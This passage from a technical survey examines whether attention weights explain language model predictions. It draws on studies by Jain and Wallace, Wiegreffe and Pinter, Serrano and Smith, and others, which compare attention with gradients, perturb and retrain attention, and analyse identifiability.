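The gradient norm measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the input did. The other three measure saliency, meaning how much the actual input contributed to the output. For example, if $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the output is three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but $a$ contributes 0.3 and $b$ contributes 2.

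Integrated gradients also handles cases where the gradient is 0 even though the output depends on the input. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a baseline of 0 and the input of 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get the correct contribution of 1.

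Bastings and Filippova argue mainly that saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. They also find it odd to validate attention against gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

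They concede that occlusion creates unnatural inputs, that some saliency methods have given unreliable results, and that a score for each word explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a well-known failure with images, in which many saliency methods produced similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. Later work traced such failures to particular combinations of method, network and task, so they don't show that the methods are unreliable in general.

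The argument about the computation path is right in principle. It doesn't show that a particular saliency method finds the important words better than attention does, and Bastings and Filippova ran no experiments to test that.

### Attention and gradients against random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested both on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used up to 500 examples from each of four English datasets: SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, e-SNLI for inference, and AG News for topics. For each example, the procedure was:

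1. Rank the tokens by attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or by gradient.
2. Keep the top 20% and delete the rest. In a second version, replace the rest with tokens from other examples.
3. Measure how much of the original prediction survives. With $s(x)$ as the model's score for the full input, $s(r)$ for the altered one and $s(\emptyset)$ for an empty one, this is $\frac{s(r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$.
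4. Do the same with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat.

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and 0.50 for an empty review, so the two words preserve 79% of the full review's gain over the empty one. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random word sets do, the win rate is 92%. A ranking no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

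With deletion, the win rates were:

| Dataset | Attention, median (range) | Gradient, median (range) | Models below 50%, attention | Models below 50%, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 57.5% (45.4–68.4) | 46.0% (40.5–56.0) | 1 | 5 |
| IMDB | 71.3% (44.0–94.9) | 68.6% (42.6–91.4) | 1 | 2 |
| e-SNLI | 71.1% (63.7–86.4) | 53.9% (29.5–97.2) | 0 | 2 |
| AG News | 56.0% (47.5–70.8) | 48.7% (39.1–60.7) | 2 | 5 |

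In 18 of the 56 cases, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones, and 14 of those 18 involved gradients. The gradient often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient ranking from Llama 3.1 selected "a" but none of the adjectives, and it did worse than every random set.

The plain gradient, which attention weights had failed to match in 2019, was often a poor measure of importance in these language models. Attention did better in most cases, though on SST-2 and AG News it was often only slightly better than chance.

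The results also depend on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on IMDB, attention did better with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). The Qwen 2.5 results on e-SNLI are much better evidence because the win rate was nearly the same with both methods, about 77%. The wording of the prompt mattered too. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate for gradients varied from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. But GPT-2 answered only about a third of those questions correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

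This result doesn't count against saliency methods in general. Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needed too much memory. In a separate test on BERT, an older transformer, integrated gradients preserved more of the prediction than attention did on SST-2 and less on IMDB. Developers probably have to test any method on their own model and task.

Human judgement didn't help identify the good explanations. For three of the models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared each example's win rate with the overlap between the chosen tokens and the words people had marked as relevant. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 350 to 490 examples each, these comparisons could have missed a correlation of 0.1, but not a strong one.

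### Right on average, wrong in detail

Attention seems to be a better measure of importance when researchers average over a whole document. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, added up the attention each token received from all heads and all later positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared this total with a gradient-based estimate of the token's influence on all the model's outputs, after removing the average effect of position. Over 85 documents, the mean rank correlation was 0.534, or 0.635 when they also accounted for the size of the value vectors. The correlation was close to zero when they paired the attention from one document with the influence from another.

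This match is much closer than many earlier comparisons found, although it was measured with Spearman's correlation, which usually gives higher numbers than Kendall's tau. The match may also partly reflect the text rather than this model's attention, because some words are useful to almost any model that predicts the text. Token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, agreed with the transformers' attention about as well as influence in a transformer did. A document-wide average also can't show which token determined a particular output.

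Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found both the broad match and the mismatch in detail in a small two-layer transformer trained on number theory. The model classifies elliptic curves, equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, by their rank. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions, and one of rank 1 has infinitely many. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the others. The model classified about 99% of curves correctly.

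Konda trained 50 such models, and all of them gave prime positions more attention than composite ones, at least twice as much on average in the first layer. That is the correct general pattern. To find out which positions mattered most in one representative model, he used activation patching. He copied the internal vector at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, and measured how far the output moved towards the rank-0 result. These are averages over 200 pairs of curves:

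| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Attention was highest at a position that had hardly any effect and almost zero at the position with the largest effect. Three of the ten positions with the largest effects were composite. A reader would learn from the heatmap that primes matter but would misidentify which prime matters most.

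The attention weights in this comparison come from one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head may have passed on more information from position 31. But Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. The effects are also small, at most 3.4% of the difference between the two outputs, because the model combines evidence from many positions. Patching replaces the vector at a position, not the attention weight on it. To test whether the prediction depended on the attention to position 11, a researcher would have to change that weight without changing the input.

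## Changing the weights while the input stays the same

To change only the attention weights, a researcher computes the hidden states from the input as usual, averages them with different weights, and passes the result through the rest of the model to get a prediction. If the prediction barely changes, it did not depend much on the original weights.

Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept the input fixed in the second half of their 2019 study, with the same classifiers they had used to compare attention with gradients. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, we can't conclude from a heatmap that the model made its prediction because it attended to the highlighted words.

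### Shuffled weights

For each test example, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. They measured the total variation distance between each new prediction and the original, and took the median. Shuffling keeps the same values, so a heatmap with one dark word still has one dark word, but usually a different one.

Shuffling the BiLSTM's attention weights hardly changed many of its predictions, even when one word had originally received a large weight. The main exception was the hospital records that the model had classified as showing diabetes, where the predictions changed a lot. Jain and Wallace suspected that such records contain a few words that almost certainly indicate diabetes, and that the prediction drops when those words lose their large weights. The average record has 1,858 tokens, so a large weight moved to a random position will nearly always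 land on some other word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling also considerably affected answers to questions about CNN news articles. The model has to answer these questions by picking one name out of many, so it matters which position supplies the name. A film review is different because dozens of words may point to the same verdict.

### A search for the most different heatmap

Random shuffling may miss alternatives that would preserve a prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For a given example with original weights $\hat\alpha$ and prediction $\hat y$, they looked for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

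$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

on the condition that

$$\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y^{(i)},\hat y\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i$$

where $\hat y^{(i)}$ is the prediction with weights $\alpha^{(i)}$. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives, so that the search doesn't find the same one $k$ times. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes can add up over many possible answers. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and used an ordinary gradient-based optimiser. They then kept the largest divergence among the alternatives that met the limit.

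Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put most of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also changed the score only slightly, by a median of 0.006.

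In every dataset, many examples had alternatives with a divergence close to the maximum of 0.69. Concentrated weights were harder to replace than evenly spread ones, but this tendency was weak. The positive diabetes cases were again an exception, since the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights.

A limit of 0.01 on the change in probability is less strict when the model is confident. A binary classifier turns a score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the original probability is 0.01, any new probability from 0 to 0.02 counts as unchanged, so $z$ can take any value below about −3.9. If the original probability is 0.5, $z$ must stay within about 0.04 of zero. The output function, rather than the attention layer, may therefore account for some of the freedom the search found to change the attention weights.

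A successful search shows that at least one very different set of weights preserves the prediction, though most other changes might alter it. A small median change in the output after shuffling the weights is stronger evidence that the distribution of attention didn't matter for that prediction.

### Why different weights can give the same output

Suppose three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give the average (0.5, 0.5). The two sets of weights have no position in common, so their divergence is at its maximum, but the rest of the model receives the same vector from both.

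The softmax never produces exact zeros, but many alternative weightings contain none. Moving $t$ from each of the first two weights to the third gives $(0.5-t,\ 0.5-t,\ 2t)$, which produces the same weighted average for every $t$ from 0 to 0.5. With $t = 0.1$, the weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

The weights can still matter, because only changes in certain directions leave the average unchanged. If the weights were (0.8, 0.2, 0), the average would be (0.8, 0.2), which could lead to a different prediction.

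The number of such directions grows with the length of the input. With $n$ positions and value vectors of $d$ entries, keeping the average the same imposes $d$ equations on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least $n-d-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. In the example, this minimum is 0, and alternative weights exist only because the third vector is the average of the other two. When $n$ is greater than $d+1$, alternative weights exist for any value vectors.

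A binary classifier leaves far more freedom, because it turns the average into a single score. If $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer, then, leaving out any constant,

$$z = \theta\cdot\sum_j \alpha_j h_j = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = \theta\cdot h_j$$

Each word contributes one number, $s_j$, and only the weighted average of these numbers has to stay the same. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the weights can change in 177 independent directions without affecting the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore not surprised that Jain and Wallace could find alternative weights.

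Under the same formula, attention could move from "waste" to "was" with little effect on the prediction if both hidden states have an $s_j$ of about −4.6, because full attention to either then gives a probability of 0.01. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state of "was" also contains information about the words around it, so it could well be negative even though the word is neutral. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states in such models are often very similar, which makes cases like this more likely. The model may therefore have relied heavily on the word "waste", whose effect had already spread to other positions. A researcher would have to change the word rather than the weights to test this.

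### Long inputs in transformers

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result for transformers. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely, and show that the weights are not identifiable once the input has sufficiently more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries. BERT-base, a transformer from 2018, can read 512 tokens and has value vectors with 64 entries (*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, 2021). With a 512-token input, the weights for each query can therefore change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the head's output.

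It remains to show that the alternatives are proper attention weights, with no negative values. Brunner and colleagues start from the original weights $a$ and a direction $\tilde a$ that leaves both the output and the sum unchanged. They then move along this direction until a weight reaches zero, which happens after a distance of

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\,\tilde a_i<0} \frac{a_i}{|\tilde a_i|}$$

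Softmax weights are all positive, so this distance is always greater than zero. With the three value vectors above, one such direction is (−1, −1, 2). From the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the largest possible step is 0.3, which leads to (0.3, 0, 0.7). Both sets of weights give the average (0.65, 0.35), but the largest weight is at the first position in the original set and at the third position in the new one.

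From the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest step in the same direction is only 0.01, which gives (0.97, 0, 0.03). A reader would draw the same conclusion from either heatmap. The proof shows that infinitely many alternatives exist, but not that any of them look very different. When a head puts almost all its weight on one token, the alternatives may all be close to the original.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed removing the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In the three-vector example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have the effective attention (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

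On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, ordinary and effective attention in BERT were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaks at the special token that separates two passages. Effective attention has no such peak, which supports an earlier suspicion that attention to this token does nothing.

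Effective attention is useful for finding large weights that make no difference. It is less suitable as a replacement heatmap because it can give a third of the weight to a position that the model ignored, as in the example. Its values can also be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares of attention.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to solve this problem with a modified version whose weights always sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights can't be negative, but they can be. For example, if three positions have values 0, 1 and 2 and original weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the modified weights are approximately 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

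### Removing what the model attended to most

A researcher can also set individual weights to zero, which removes those items from the average. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) did this and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 leaves 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, and the classifier might react to its unusual size.

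Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to recognise the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and to predict ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each dataset had five or ten classes. One of their main models first attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences of the document. They changed only the weights on the sentences, usually ten or fewer per document.

Removing the most attended sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the model's decision stayed the same in roughly 86 to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest this is because the relevant information often appears more than once. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic.

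A little algebra shows why a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Let $s_j$ be the score that sentence $j$ contributes to one class and $\bar s$ the weighted average of these scores. Removing sentence $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the average by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(\bar s - s_j)$$

The effect of removing a sentence depends on its weight and on how far its score is from the weighted average. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 1, 3 and −2, the average is 1.3. Removing the first sentence, which has the most weight, raises the average to 1.75. Removing the second, which has half as much weight, lowers it to about 0.57, which is much more likely to change the decision.

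Serrano and Smith's next test allows for repeated information by removing several items. They removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and did the same with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer removals, attention has not identified the smallest set of items that the decision needs.

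Attention usually did better than the random ranking, but often much worse than the gradient rankings. In 16 tested combinations of dataset and model, an encoder mixed information between positions. In ten of these, the plain gradient gave a smaller set than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

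This comparison is better evidence against attention than the 86 to 91% figure. Repeated information makes it hard for any ranking to change a decision with one removal, but it doesn't explain why ranking by gradient gave smaller sets. The gradient has an advantage because it measures how the decision responds to changes in the weights, which is close to what the test measures. Still, an explanation of a decision should also identify what the decision responds to.

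Serrano and Smith describe their test as less demanding than that of Jain and Wallace, who asked whether attention explains a prediction in terms of the input words. A heatmap can do that only if the weights show which hidden states mattered and each hidden state mainly represents its own word. Serrano and Smith tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly. Attention that passes this test can still be misleading about words, but if it fails, there is little reason to trust the word-level explanation.

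The results depended strongly on the encoder. In models with a single attention layer over all the words and a recurrent encoder, the decision often changed only after a very large share of the words had been removed. When the encoder mixed information only between close neighbours, far fewer removals were enough to change it. Without an encoder, the number fell further, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent encoder apparently spreads the decisive information over many hidden states, so removing a few has little effect.

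### One decoding step at a time

A translation model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so its output is much easier to change than a sentiment classifier's label for a film review. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a recurrent German-English model and changed its attention weights at one decoding step at a time. They kept the previous words of the translation fixed and checked whether the model still chose the same next word.

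In one example, the model translates a sentence about making material accessible to everyone. When it produces "accessible", most of its attention is on the German equivalent, "verfügbar". When Moradi and colleagues gave "verfügbar" no weight and "alle" (everyone) the most, the model still chose "accessible".

They ran the test on 139,465 output tokens. Function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, made up 68% of these, and content words made up the rest. The table shows how often the model still chose the same token:

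| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new top position | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weight for every position | 53% | 11% |
| Top position removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three changes | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Top position only | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, others made equal | 86% | 86% |

The 68% and 21% are lower bounds on the share of tokens that have an alternative, because Moradi and colleagues tried only three changes and a full search might find alternatives for more tokens.

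The gap arises because function words can often be predicted from the words before them, while content words depend more on the source. After "a lot", for example, the next word is very likely "of", whatever the German sentence means. Moving the attention away from the right place therefore usually changes content words. The content words that survived were often easy to predict as well. "Course" survived in 87% of cases and "bit" in 88%, probably because they complete common phrases such as "of course" and "a little bit".

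Producing function words still required some information from the source. When all the weights were zero, commas were the only tokens the model still produced correctly. For many function words, a rough average of the source sentence seems to be enough, and it matters little which positions contribute most.

Changing the attention weights left the end-of-sentence token unchanged in 94% of cases. Earlier research had found hidden units in translation models that track output length, and Moradi and colleagues think that the end of a sentence depends on these units. An attention heatmap of the last step is therefore unlikely to show why a translation stopped too early.

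Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions, but their results for content words are more favourable to attention than this suggests. Only 15% of content words stayed the same when they removed the most attended position, while 83% did when they kept only that position. The most attended hidden state was therefore usually both necessary and sufficient for the model's choice. The example of "accessible" is an exception.

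These results are about hidden states, not words. Koehn and Knowles found that the weights in a German-to-English model were off by one position. A test like Moradi and colleagues' could have shown that those weights mattered, but not that the column labels were wrong.

### Fixed and redirected attention in language models

Both Jain and Wallace and Moradi and colleagues used models with a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith changed the weights only in the last attention layer. A modern language model has hundreds of heads, and the attention weights of some barely depend on the content of the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, looked for heads whose attention weights varied little from one text to another. Halfway through training, they gave a quarter of the heads fixed weights, based on each head's average over a sample of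 texts. These heads still passed on information about the current text through their value vectors, but in proportions that no longer depended on that text.

After the models completed their training, perplexity was only 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention in a model with 124 million parameters, and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the loss in the smaller model. For the same amount of training text, removing the low-variation heads entirely gave worse results than fixing their weights. The heads were therefore useful, even though a heatmap of their weights would look much the same for another text. The chosen heads also tended to spread their attention widely, giving the most recent 64 tokens 19.0% of it, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers.

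Because the models continued to train, their other parameters could adapt to the fixed attention weights. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do without after further training, which may be more than a finished model could lose without retraining.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights of trained language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer. With the largest constant, 2, these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention. The change made no difference to how well GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA-3.2 model used earlier context. A larger LLaMA model showed preliminary signs of harm, and the gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

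Yet predictions depended on some of these words. At 16 of the 21 distances tested in OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

That conclusion goes too far. They verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but measured many of the effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90. Extra attention may also be useless even if the original attention was essential. Removing the original attention would better test whether the models needed it.

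### Weights that the model would not have produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights as if they were independent of the model. The model computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. An optimiser finds the alternative weights separately for each example, and there may be no attention layer that would produce them for the whole dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternatives might be very unlikely under their models.

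Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues made this argument more precise for transformers in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021). If a head's queries and keys have 64 entries, its matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning at most 64 of its rows are independent. Brunner and colleagues had required their alternative weights to be positive and sum to 1, but not to come from a score matrix with this limit.

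To see whether this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews. For each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they used the method of Brunner and colleagues to construct 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights, then worked backwards to the scores that would have produced them. The rank of the scores was too high in every case, so the head could not have generated any of these alternatives. But random matrices nearly always have the highest possible rank, so this doesn't rule out other alternatives that the head could generate. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are closer to unique than the earlier proof suggested, but still not always unique.

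The objection refutes the idea that an alternative heatmap is an equally good account of what the model did. The model attended to "waste", not "was". Showing that the prediction would have been the same with the attention switched to "was" doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way.

The objection is weaker when changing the weights is used to test cause and effect. To find out whether a component matters, researchers routinely change it while holding everything else fixed, even if it would never have changed that way by itself. Unusual weights could produce an average unlike any the model encountered in training, but this would be more likely to change the prediction than preserve it. If 100 random shuffles leave a prediction almost unchanged, the exact distribution of attention probably didn't matter for that prediction. The objection applies more strongly to the adversarial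 search, because the search selects the rare weights that happen to preserve the prediction.

### More than one explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, since they regard attention as providing one possible explanation, not the only one. Suppose a review calls a film dull and its acting terrible. A model that attends to "dull" and classifies the review as negative could have reached the same result by attending to "terrible", but that doesn't mean "dull" played no part.

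Jain and Wallace considered this possibility. They would prefer a model to highlight all plausible reasons, but they accept that a sufficient reason may be enough for some purposes. Highlighting "dull" may be fine for a user who wants to check that a verdict has some support in the text. A developer who wants to know whether the verdict would change without that word needs more information, because "terrible" might keep it the same.

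This defence is harder to apply to the review with "waste" and "was", because no reader would accept "was" as a reason to call a film bad. If the hidden state at "was" supports a negative verdict, the information must come from elsewhere in the review or from an association the model learned in training. Each heatmap might then correctly identify a hidden state that was sufficient for the prediction, but the one highlighting "was" would be misleading about the word itself.

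The objection therefore shows that we can't conclude attention to "waste" had no role just because attention to "was" would have worked too, but it doesn't show that the model called the review negative only because it attended to "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention doesn't reveal how it gets from input to output. They wanted to see a trained model that does produce such different weights, so they set out to build one.

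## Retraining models to test their attention

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each example, with few constraints. Retraining constrains the weights much more, because a single set of parameters has to produce them for every text, including texts outside the training data. If a retrained model predicts as well as the original with very different attention, then a model can learn to produce such alternative weights.

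But the rest of the model adapts to the new attention, as it did when Li and colleagues fixed some heads' weights during training. Retraining can therefore show that a task doesn't require a particular pattern of attention, but not that the original model could have performed the task without the pattern it had learned.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. They used Jain and Wallace's film reviews, newsgroup posts and diabetes records. Two further tasks were to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia in hospital records (Anemia) and business from world news (AG News). They scored the models by F1 on one of the two classes. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

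### Models with equal weights

In one test, they trained a model whose attention weights were always equal, so that it took a plain average of the hidden states:

| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

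Learned attention clearly helped with the hospital records but made almost no difference for the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that there is no point in asking whether attention explains predictions on a task that doesn't need it. They dropped the news datasets from their other tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but an ordinary AG News classifier may still depend on its attention weights, because its hidden states were not trained to work with a plain average.

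Translation models depend on attention far more than text classifiers do. Bastings and Filippova cite 2019 experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal attention weights made a translation model substantially worse, while random weights hardly affected text classifiers.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found a similar divide in transformers. They replaced attention with random mixing proportions, which they set before training and used for every text. This model judged the sentiment of Yelp reviews correctly 92.6% of the time, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary transformer. But when it had to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, it was right only 11.2% of the time, while the ordinary transformer was always right. Picking a listed value at random would give about 13%.

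When Dong and colleagues instead froze only the parameters that compute queries and keys, the attention weights still varied with the text, and accuracy on the lookup task was 97.0%. The model needed weights that respond to the input, but it did not need to learn how to compute them. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing the attention parameters at random values also made little difference to classifiers trained only on labelled examples, except on the Pathfinder task.

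Much of the 2019 debate was therefore about sentiment classification, which needs learned attention less than most tasks do. Results on that task may not carry over to translation or to retrieving information from a prompt.

### Other seeds and a trained adversary

Two models can differ in their attention just because they started from different random parameters. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds and compared their attention weights with those of the original. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on Diabetes they varied a lot for records without the disease. That variation makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those records.

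The variation also weakens heatmaps as evidence, as it did for the reviews with altered articles, because a heatmap from one model may not hold for another model that performs equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a model meant to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each example, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

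where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The total variation distance (TVD) penalises different predictions, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) rewards different attention. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. At $\lambda = 0.0008$, the adversary gains from increasing the divergence by 1 as long as this moves the predicted probability by less than 0.0008. The correct labels don't appear in the loss, so the adversary learns the task only by imitation.

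These are the adversaries with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4, where the maximum is 0.69:

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Divergence of attention | TVD | TVD at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
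| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The last column is a useful control, because training with $\lambda = 0$ does not reward the model for changing its attention. On IMDb, such a model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.011 on average, and its attention by 0.043. Raising the divergence in attention to 0.405 added just 0.003 to the difference in predictions.

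Under stronger pressure, F1 on IMDb was still 0.888 when the divergence was almost at its maximum. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690, below the score with equal weights, at a divergence of 0.646. Attending to roughly the right places evidently matters much more for the diabetes records than for the film reviews.

The trained adversaries were also more constrained than Jain and Wallace's search, which changed the attention weights more for a given change in the predictions. For example, in a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

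An adversary is a different model from the original and may reach the same predictions in a different way. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that training a model for different attention makes it redistribute information among its hidden states. If so, both models' attention weights could accurately show which hidden states each model uses. The adversary is evidence against the original's heatmap only if models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had questioned.

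### Trained weights as guides

The remaining test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that computes a vector from each word alone, with no access to its neighbours. It averages these vectors using weights supplied from outside, both in training and in testing. They compared four sources of weights by the resulting F1:

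| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also outscored the BiLSTM with equal weights on all four tasks, so on these tasks good weights helped more than an encoder that reads words in context.

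The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides, except on Anemia. On SST and IMDb, they were worse than equal weights. These adversaries were trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, and their attention was further from the original's than in most of the runs in the earlier table (0.615 on IMDb). Wiegreffe and Pinter think a few telltale words in the Anemia records made the original weights hard to replace, so the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's.

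They take the results as evidence that trained attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to the label. That is right, but the results don't show that the weights are faithful to the BiLSTM. The simple classifier does well if the weights pick out words that predict the label, whether or not the BiLSTM relied on those words. A person who had never seen the BiLSTM might provide equally good weights by marking the words that seem relevant to the label.

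The weights can also carry information that isn't in the highlighted words. A BiLSTM reads the whole text before it sets its weights, so it could, for example, put more weight on full stops in negative reviews. The simple classifier could learn this pattern, although full stops don't make a review negative.

Weights that fail as a guide aren't necessarily unfaithful either. On IMDb, the adversary's weights were a poor guide, but the adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905 with them. Its hidden states may contain information about other words, as they probably did in the German-to-English translator whose attention was off by one position. The adversary would then need the weights, even though they would be useless to a classifier that treats each position as representing only its own word.

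### Attention from a linear model

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) did roughly the reverse in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, where they gave a BiLSTM the attention weights from a model that ignores context.

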